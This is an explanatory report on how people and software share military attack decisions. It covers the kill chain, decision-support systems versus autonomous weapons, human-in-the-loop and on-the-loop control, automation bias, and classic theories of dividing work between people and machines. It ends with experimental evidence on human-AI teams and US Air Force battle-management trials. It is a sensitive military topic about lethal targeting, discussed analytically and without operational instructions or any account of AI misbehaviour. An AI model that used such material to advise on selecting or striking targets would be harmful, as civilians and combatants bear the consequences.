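# Shared authority between people and machines in military attack decisions

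## How people and machines share an attack decision

People and machines share an attack decision when software does part of the work of finding, identifying and choosing a target, and a person keeps the power to approve the strike or stop it. Computers have helped decision-makers sort information and compare options since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). In the 1980s the United States fielded Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that combine radars, computers and missiles. If their crews allow it, these systems can fire at incoming aircraft and missiles with no further human action. Machines now do much more of the work, and do it faster. The best-known recent systems are Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting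 work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

Sensors collect more than any staff can read. Joseph Votel, a retired general who ran American operations in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026) that his forces left much of what they gathered unexamined because they had too few analysts. The argument for sharing attack decisions with machines is that if machines do the reading, people can spend their time on judgment. Whether the combination has the strengths of both depends on what each of them does at each step.

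### From detection to damage assessment

Officers call the process of identifying and striking a target the "kill chain". American planners divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Other forces divide it differently, and in practice the steps overlap and repeat. In a hypothetical case, a drone films a wood beside a road at dusk, and under the trees stands a long vehicle that may be a rocket launcher or a timber lorry.

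In the first step, detection, image-recognition software can search the video from this drone and many others and mark every object shaped like a military vehicle. An analyst then decides whether to treat each marked object as a potential target, keep watching it, delete the mark, or add it to the no-strike list of protected people and places.

To identify the vehicle, the staff must establish what it is and exactly where it is. Software can compare the video with intercepted radio traffic, satellite pictures and social-media posts from people nearby, and give the result a confidence level. A person can do the same work from fewer sources, or can check the software's match against the original pictures if there is time and the display gives access to them. The staff also estimate how long the vehicle will stay within reach, because that determines how quickly they must complete the later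 steps. Sensors have to keep tracking the vehicle; if they lose it, the staff will probably have to locate it again.

The next step is to recommend targets and ways to strike them. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks again, this time only for weapons already in the area. The software suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new damage estimate. This can all happen very quickly, and Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on a product built for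 that speed.

A commander decides whether to approve an attack, with operations staff and a military lawyer. They ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot) permit the strike, and whether the risk to civilians is acceptable. Software may supply nearly every figure they use, but governments insist that a person must make the decision. An American defence official told the news agency Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Bloomberg had also seen an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. A person starts each action under the existing rules, but the revision envisages AI starting some steps while a person supervises.

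The weapon's crew must receive and understand an order before firing. Software can write the order in the right format and send it, and the weapon may steer itself over the last stretch to the target. People should keep checking the target's identity throughout, and they can call off the attack as long as communications work and the weapon still accepts commands.

After an attack, somebody has to find out what the weapon hit. Software can compare images from before and after, and a person judges whether the attack achieved its purpose. A mistaken report of success leaves a working launcher in place. First estimates are rough, so staffs do not usually recommend a second strike based on them alone, though a confirmed miss can lead to one.

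By the time the commander looks at the vehicle, software may have picked it out of several hundred others, labelled it, ranked it and paired it with a bomb. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Human staffs partly did this too, because commanders never saw the raw intelligence. But a commander could ask an analyst why one lorry looked suspicious and expect an answer. The value of the commander's approval now depends a good deal on whether the commander can get similar explanations from the software.

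### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or course of action, but leaves the choice to a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three things that such software can do: describe a situation, forecast what will happen, and recommend an action. One system may do any or all of them. Wood and colleagues likewise distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. The distinction matters because putting a vehicle at the top of a target list comes much closer to a decision to attack it than tagging it in a video does.

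An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The US Department of Defense (2023) uses this definition in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun therefore point to limits set beforehand on target types, area and duration, and to means of stopping the weapon. For decision support, they see safety as depending on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. They worry that a user may become a "passive approver".

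Many systems fit either description, depending on how a force sets them up, so the label describes how a machine is used at least as much as the machine itself. In one mode, a Patriot battery's operator decides whether to fire, and in another the battery fires by itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

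### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of automation

A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs their approval for each attack, and "on the loop" if the machine attacks unless they stop it. If the person does nothing, the machine attacks only in the second case.

The two terms describe only the last step, and a machine can do a great deal before it. A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from showing information to acting alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Patriot's modes, which can be ordered by level of automation.

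| Patriot mode | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and displays a radar track | Judges whether the track is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Also assigns the identity | Decides whether to engage |
| Semiautomatic engagement | Also picks out and ranks the threats | Fires |
| Automatic engagement | Also fires at threats that meet set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

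In the first three modes, the operator is in the loop. An operator who approves a shot in manual identification has examined the track's speed, position and signals, while one who approves a shot in semiautomatic engagement may have examined only a ranked list.

The situation can also change after an operator approves an attack. American policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, and a particular formation of tanks counts as such a group. Just Security describes a case in which a swarm of drones is sent against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and arrives to find the tanks scattered. The attack was approved when the tanks were still in formation, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

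More human control is not always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the F/A-18, a carrier-based fighter. Its pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can, but they still watch and remain responsible. This works well for a launch because the aim is clear and the conditions are familiar, but attack decisions seldom have either. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, prefers to describe agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, across many places and connected systems. That description fits the timber lorry example better than the idea of one person operating one switch.

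### Why the decision is hard

Commanders have little time to decide whether to attack. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes commanders who must answer for machine recommendations that they cannot fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". They may have even less time against a ballistic missile. Faster software does not necessarily help, because a staff that receives more recommendations per hour has less time to check each one. Critics made this complaint at a Washington hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

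An aircraft's identity is often unclear too. Air-defence crews send aircraft an electronic query that friendly ones should answer automatically, but a missing reply proves little because the equipment may be faulty. Under a 1991 US Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, crews that got no reply were to assign as many air units as possible to the unidentified contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume it was an enemy.

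Enemies also try to make the machine give a wrong answer. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals) among the causes of weapon failure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an adversary could corrupt the data a system learns from. A machine that performs well on a test range may therefore do worse in conditions that an enemy has created to make it fail.

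A wrong shot can kill civilians or friendly troops, and failing to fire can let a missile through to a ship or a town. Simple decision theory shows the trade-off between these errors. Let *p* be the chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile, *W* the harm from shooting down a harmless one and *M* the harm from letting an attacker through. Firing has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, that is, when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). If a crew thinks a missed attacker is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold is one in five, and an aircraft at that threshold is harmless four times out of five. Crews on watch don't calculate this, but a crew that expects an attack will fire on weaker evidence than one that does not, and only better information can reduce both errors at once.

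### Three ways the arrangement can fail

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. In a hypothetical case, an operator can see that an aircraft is climbing steadily along a civilian route but fires because the display labels it "hostile". Acting on wrong machine advice like this is a commission error, while failing to act because the machine gave no alert is an omission error.

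A crew cannot judge how much weight to give a machine's output from its detection rate alone. If 10 of 1,000 radar tracks are hostile, and a machine flags nine of those ten but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 59 tracks, of which nine are hostile. A crew that has heard only that the machine catches 90 per cent of attackers could easily treat each flag as near-certain, even though only about 15 per cent of the flags are correct.

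People can also trust a machine too little. In algorithm aversion, they reject machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. For example, an officer who saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher last week might ignore its correct warning today. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the machine is. Simply telling crews to doubt the machine is therefore a poor solution, because it may reduce automation bias only by causing aversion.

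Takeover surprise occurs when a person is handed control without knowing what the machine has been doing or why. For example, a missile crew might watch its system run itself for six quiet hours, then hear an alarm and have 20 seconds to work out which of nine tracks the computer was following. The crew lacks situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The crew may also be out of practice, since people who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it. Kahn and colleagues single out the handover from system to person as a possible weak point even where a human is in the loop.

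Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each participant in an act feels less responsible because other people, or a machine, share in it. For instance, an analyst forwards a target nominated by software because a commander will check it, and the commander approves it because the analyst and the software already have. Neither feels responsible for the killing. Researchers also study the moral buffer, which is the psychological distance that a machine or its display puts between a person and the harm they cause. A related concept is the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its results. These feelings don't determine who is legally responsible, so a commander who hardly feels responsible for a strike may still be fully answerable for it.

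### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of what people and machines do well can explain why a division of labour ought to work, but not whether a tired crew will behave as assumed. Trials that compare a person and machine working together with each working alone come closest to answering the central question, but their results apply only to the tasks and machines tested. In experiments on civilians, researchers control when the machine's advice is wrong, so they can trace a mistake to its cause, but the participants have no military training and no lives are at stake. Experiments on soldiers and cadets use participants with military training, but they are not under fire.

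Investigations of real shootdowns and false alarms examine decisions made in real danger, which laboratory studies lack. But investigators start with cases in which something went wrong, and they can't calculate an error rate without also counting the uneventful days. Reports from current wars provide the only direct evidence of how forces use these systems now, but they rely on secret records, unnamed officials and people with a stake in the findings. Tests of remedies can show that new training or a different display changes what people do during the test, but it is much harder to find out whether the change lasts through months of routine and then a real attack.

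## Theories of what machines and people each do better

The idea that people and machines should each do the part of a job they do better is older than targeting software. Engineers applied it to air traffic control in the 1950s and still disagree about it.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on the design of a future air traffic control system. It included 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the day.

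| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively (working out what follows from given facts), including calculation |
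| Reasoning inductively (drawing general conclusions from particular cases) | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers might build later, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They were therefore more cautious than a literal reading of their list, which would have engineers automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people.

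Much of the left-hand column is now out of date. Machines can detect fainter signals and store far more information than people can. Machine learning is a kind of induction, because a program draws a general pattern from examples. Fitts wrote in 1962 that once researchers understand how a person performs a function, they should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well. If he was right, the left-hand column lists functions that researchers do not yet understand, and it will shrink as they learn more.

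Critics also complain that the list has no place for tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly, the latter perhaps including identifying a vehicle under trees at dusk. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough scientific theory that explains most decisions to automate, but they do not think engineers should use it as a manual. As a theory, it can explain why armed forces gave radar tracking to computers first, but it cannot establish whether a commander should trust a computer's target list.

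### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage.

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) sets out the scale's ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level 10 the computer acts without human input. A person in the loop is therefore at level 5 or below, and a person on the loop is at about level 6. In a Patriot battery's semiautomatic mode, the computer does most of the first two stages and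 part of the third.

Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers judge each level of automation first by its effect on the person's performance, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. Software that ranks targets more accurately than an analyst could still be a bad choice if analysts who use it stop looking at the images.

The stages are harder to separate in targeting than in the model. Software that filters drone video belongs to the analysis stage, but it also determines which vehicles the commander can later choose from. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in practice.

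### Uncertainty and slow reasoning

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering professor, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require, extending a scheme that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Skills are practised, almost automatic actions, such as holding an aircraft level. Rules are procedures, such as the checklist a pilot follows when a warning light comes on. People need knowledge when no procedure fits, as in 2009, when the captain of an airliner that had lost both engines over New York worked out that he should land on the Hudson River. Expertise comes from using knowledge in very different conditions, so a pilot who has coped with many failures is more expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without trouble.

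Cummings would automate tasks that rely on skills if the sensors are reliable, and tasks that follow rules if engineers have tested the rules well. In tasks that need knowledge, machines can sort and filter information for a person. Cummings left tasks that need expertise to people, with machines as aids, because programs considered only the variables their designers had thought to include.

Whether a person or a machine does better depends as much on the amount of uncertainty as on the type of task. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) thought that a drone could hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, but could not tell whether it had found a particular person and would kill nobody else. Part of the evidence was a program that correctly named only 15.8 per cent of images when choosing from some 22,000 categories. Image recognition has improved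 enormously since, so machines can now do some of what Cummings reserved for people. Uncertainty is still a good reason for caution, because better software cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

The law requires anyone planning an attack to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, argues that these judgments need slow, deliberate reasoning. Psychologists distinguish this from fast, automatic thinking, which works well for routine tasks but tends to suppress doubt, ignore missing evidence and favour what a person already believes.

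Sharkey describes five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks a target with no human involvement.

Sharkey accepts the first level, accepts the second only if the person has enough time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the other three. The second level is risky because people may simply accept the target at the top of a ranked list. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt these levels and propose rules for setting the level required for each use of a weapon, based on its mission, its surroundings and how it works.

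Sharkey's standard requires more than having a person approve a target that a program has selected, although this is what many people mean by having a human in the loop.

Cummings and Sharkey both value human judgment, but Cummings values experts' ability to size up a situation quickly and intuitively, without comparing every option. Sharkey distrusts quick intuition in targeting. A commander with ninety seconds to decide cannot satisfy both. Sharkey's case is probably stronger where commanders get little feedback. Pilots learn from every landing whether they judged it well, but a commander who orders a strike on a building may never find out who was inside, so experience can make commanders more confident without making them more accurate.

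### Five tasks in an attack

Under all the theories, tracking many objects at once is a job for the machine. It can follow hundreds of tracks without tiring, while people, according to Cummings, find it very hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. The job still belongs to the machine with recent AI, and machines can now search video, radio traffic and text as well as radar, which largely explains why Maven needs so few people.

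Under Fitts's list, people would classify a blip, because in 1951 they were better than machines at recognising patterns. The four-stage model counts this task as analysis. In Cummings's scheme, it is rule-based if the aircraft is following a known route and answering queries, but knowledge-based if the signs conflict. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings still wanted people to identify moving targets. Image-recognition software could correctly label a school bus or fire engine in a normal position but mislabel it in an unusual one, such as on its side, and vehicles on battlefields are often in unusual positions.

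The relative strengths of people and machines have changed more for identifying targets than for any of the other tasks. Current software handles odd angles and poor light much better than earlier software did, and with good data it should outperform a tired analyst. Its advantage shrinks when the data are bad. If an aircraft does not answer an electronic query, the software cannot determine the reason any better than the crew can, and a good decoy may fool both.

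Judging intent means working out, for instance, whether the people in a lorry are fleeing a battle or moving up to join it. The older theories leave this to people because it takes induction and judgment under uncertainty. Peter Layton argues in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that AI does not have human will and arguably cannot understand it. As a claim about what machines can do, this is now hard to defend, because a language model given a set of intercepted messages can produce several explanations of what the senders are planning and list the evidence that would distinguish them.

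As of 2026, it is an open question whether officers or models judge hostile intent better, although the theories treated this as a human strength. Confirmed examples are scarce, because people who die in an attack cannot explain what they were doing, and enemies try to make hostile movements look innocent. These problems affect officers as well as models. People also readily see intentions where there are none, which is one of the faults Sharkey finds in automatic thinking. Armed forces have published little that would allow a fair comparison.

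Weighing civilian harm combines an estimate with a value judgment. Machines are well suited to much of the estimate, which covers how many people are likely to be in a building and what a given bomb would do to them. The value judgment is whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and all the theories favour a person for this. AI has improved the estimates and can now also write a plausible argument about the value judgment. But there is no agreed set of right answers to test that argument against, so greater accuracy cannot settle who should decide.

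Numbers can also distort judgment. Layton expects AI to pull decisions towards whatever staffs can count. He suggests that this may have encouraged attrition in Ukraine, but concedes that the idea is "conceivable, but unprovable". In a single strike, for example, if a screen shows an estimate of three deaths but no figure for the effect of destroying a town's only bakery, it is easy to forget the bakery.

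The last task is noticing that a situation is new. Fitts's reasoning would assign this to people because they can improvise, and Cummings's would do so because they have expertise. Older programs dealt badly with anything their designers had not anticipated. Current models handle many unfamiliar situations, and engineers can add a separate check that warns when incoming data look unlike the training data. This has probably narrowed people's advantage, but a model can still give a wrong answer with high confidence when a situation is new, especially if an enemy has designed the situation to fool it. A person will catch the mistake only by checking more than the model's label, and people who have watched a machine succeed for months have little reason to do so.

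### The case that people are the weaker party

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Heller (2023) argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and does what he intends to do. Heller argues that decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this. Real soldiers have cognitive and social biases and physical limits, and danger and uncertainty make their decisions worse. He answers the objection that machines lack compassion by arguing that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. He thinks that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, as sensors and AI improve.

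He also argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the people who chose its targeting rules made the decision, not the weapon carrying them out.

Real cases support his low opinion of human performance. In 1994 American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller in an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but another controller in the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown, according to Cummings's article in Technology and Society. Even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react, and fatigue and stress worsen performance.

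Cummings concludes that the most meaningful human control comes before an attack, when people decide which targets to strike and under what conditions. A weapon that finds its own targets should have to do better in rigorous tests than people do in similar circumstances. Heller also prefers this approach, which both call "meaningful human certification".

The evidence about human weakness is convincing, but much of it concerns people who are rushed or in danger. Commanders can change some of those conditions by allowing more time, as Sharkey would want, or by keeping the person who decides away from the fighting. That would help only up to a point, since Cummings notes that drone operators, who are in no physical danger, still struggle to absorb a lot of information quickly.

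Evidence that people make mistakes does not show that machines make fewer. To find out, a force would have to test both on the same cases, including some that an enemy had designed to confuse them. The mistakes may also differ in scale, because faulty software can repeat the same error in every unit that uses it, while an angry pilot may carry out one unlawful attack. A precise weapon does not correct a human mistake about the target. In 1999, faulty maps and a poor review led planners to mistake the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a warehouse about 500 yards away. An American aircraft bombed the embassy with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three journalists.

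Heller's argument challenges the view that shared authority is a safeguard. If soldiers are as unreliable as he believes, so are the officers who approve a machine's recommendations, and their approval may add little safety. Forces could take people out of the final decision, as Heller would allow, or give them a job they can do well instead of a hurried approval at the end.

### What automation leaves for people

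Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They reject the assumption, made when work is divided by comparing abilities, that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. ("MABA-MABA" is a nickname for Fitts's list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) In targeting, for example, an analyst who used to search hours of drone video may now review only the vehicles that software has marked. Without seeing the ordinary traffic, the analyst gradually loses the sense of what is normal on that road, which is needed to spot a wrong mark.

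Dekker and Woods would therefore ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" instead of asking who does what. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) finds a related problem in Fitts's programme, which used training, design and automation to make people perform more like the machines they worked with.

Despite their objection, an engineer still has to decide whether software should rank targets or only display them, and advice about how people and machines should work together does not settle that. De Winter and Dodou argue that no useful theory can include every influence on a task, and that performance is still the main reason to automate. Designers can combine the two positions by comparing abilities to find tasks worth automating, then examining the job that would remain for people before they go ahead. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted as much when they wrote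 that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described what that remaining job tends to involve. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the ones they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also get less practice, so even an experienced one may lose skill after months of watching a machine. Yet they must take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

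Automating easy work may not reduce errors if it leaves people out of practice at hard work. A hypothetical air-defence crew identifies 1,000 tracks by hand, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. It gets 1 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones wrong, making 9 + 20 = 29 mistakes. A computer then takes over the easy tracks and identifies them all correctly. If lack of practice raises the crew's error rate on the hard tracks from 20 to 29 per cent, the crew still makes 29 mistakes, even though the computer makes none and saves a great deal of work.

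Operators also need time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A missile crew that has to take over in 20 seconds cannot do this, and later experiments have measured the resulting loss of situation awareness.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so Bainbridge considers it "humanly impossible" for them to watch a machine for rare faults. This is a serious problem for operators on the loop. Operators in the loop have to approve each attack, but they can do so without thinking. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

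The hardest problem for shared authority is that an organisation often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. In targeting, commanders can sometimes do this check, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". A commander cannot search ten thousand hours of video, but can watch the ten seconds that show a suspected launcher if the display makes them available. This check covers only vehicles the software has flagged, so it cannot catch a launcher the software missed.

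Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them regular practice on simulators. Systems that rarely need human help may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn so little from daily work. Having a person check every output can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

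## Trials of whether teams outperform people or machines alone

A person who checks a machine's advice will correct some of its mistakes and change some of its right answers to wrong ones. The pair does better than the machine alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce, and simple arithmetic shows how accurate the person has to be.

### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a machine labels each radar track hostile or harmless, and a person either accepts the label or overrules it. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is right, *h* the share of right labels that the person overrules, and *c* the share of wrong labels that the person overrules. With only two possible labels, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. The team's accuracy is therefore

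*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The machine alone would score *p*, so the reviewer helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *ph*.

Suppose a machine labels 90 per cent of tracks correctly, and a human reviewer overrules 10 per cent of its right labels and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 tracks, the machine gets 900 right. The reviewer wrongly overrules 90 of those and corrects 50 of the other 100, which leaves 860 right, a score of 0.86 compared with 0.90 for the machine alone. This reviewer is five times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a right one, but would have to be nine times as likely to match the machine's score, because right labels are nine times as common. If the machine were right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer would have to be 99 times as likely.

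Trusting the machine too much or too little lowers the team's score. If the reviewer trusts it too much and catches only 10 per cent of its mistakes, the team scores 0.82. If the reviewer catches half the mistakes but also rejects 30 per cent of the correct labels out of distrust, the team scores 0.68. People may also check less as the machine improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgment, cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

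Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but in war mistakes are seldom equally bad. If the 1,000 cases are all recommendations to strike, the reviewer in the first example blocks 90 valid attacks and 50 wrong ones. A commander who thinks a wrong attack is more than 1.8 times as bad as a blocked valid one would want that reviewer despite the lower accuracy.

### Experiments outside the armed forces

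*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a commander does. The study compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

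In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better of the person or machine alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a document or making an image, they scored 0.19 above it. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving a strike is a decision task, while drafting a plan of attack is closer to creation, so pairing a staff with software could help with drafting but hurt with approval.

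When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI again 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. The AI got 27 of every 100 birds wrong and the team 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. This pattern probably arises because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it. This is a problem for targeting, because a force has most reason to buy software for tasks that the software does better than its staff.

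Matching the better of the person or the machine alone is a demanding standard, since someone would have to know beforehand which is better. If law or policy requires a person to decide anyway, the comparison with people alone matters more, and people did better with the software than without it. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

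Most of those experiments used older AI, but newer systems have not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

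Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. That gives some support to the old idea of dividing work by ability, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such experiments understate how well people could perform. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten studies included conditions that gave people the correct answers during the task. Teams given both those answers and the AI's explanations tended to do better than people or AI alone (*g* = 0.30, with an uncertainty range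 that includes zero). Teams did clearly worse when they got explanations without the answers (*g* = −0.31). No study varied the feedback to test its effect, so something else may account for the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, targeting staffs are badly placed to learn, because they get so little feedback.

People can also contribute by questioning the machine. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's final answers did not simply follow the AI's. It attributed the gains to drawing out information, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree.

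Another way to combine people and machines is to let each judge separately and then merge the answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of doctors and AI models did better than either kind alone because they made different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. Much of that advantage disappears if an analyst sees the software's label before looking at the picture, because the two judgements are then no longer independent.

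### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has run trials much closer to real targeting work, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers from companies and the Air Force spend two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas building software for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and assign weapons. The battle managers work through simulated combat with and without the software.

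American and Canadian staff took part in the April 2025 trial, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The software helped them work out what they could do about each object in the scenario, from striking it to resupplying it. In July, software from seven teams matched weapons to targets by producing a ranked list of available weapons for each order, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In September, British staff joined the Americans and Canadians, and the software drafted whole courses of action, such as plans for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft to another base.

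| 2025 trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| April: possible actions | Staff with software decided seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions, with software errors on a par with human ones |
| July: weapons for targets | Software took under 10 seconds; people took about 16 minutes | Software about as accurate as people |
| September: courses of action | Software took under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | 97 per cent of the best tool's plans workable, against 48 per cent of people's |

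The Air Force both ran and graded the trials. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that the service's 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected the July data on operators' performance and workload. The September figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official account that does not explain how the graders decided a plan was "viable and tactically valid", or whether they knew which plans came from software.

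In April the staff worked first without the AI and then with it, in a similar but not identical scenario. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice or an easier second scenario.

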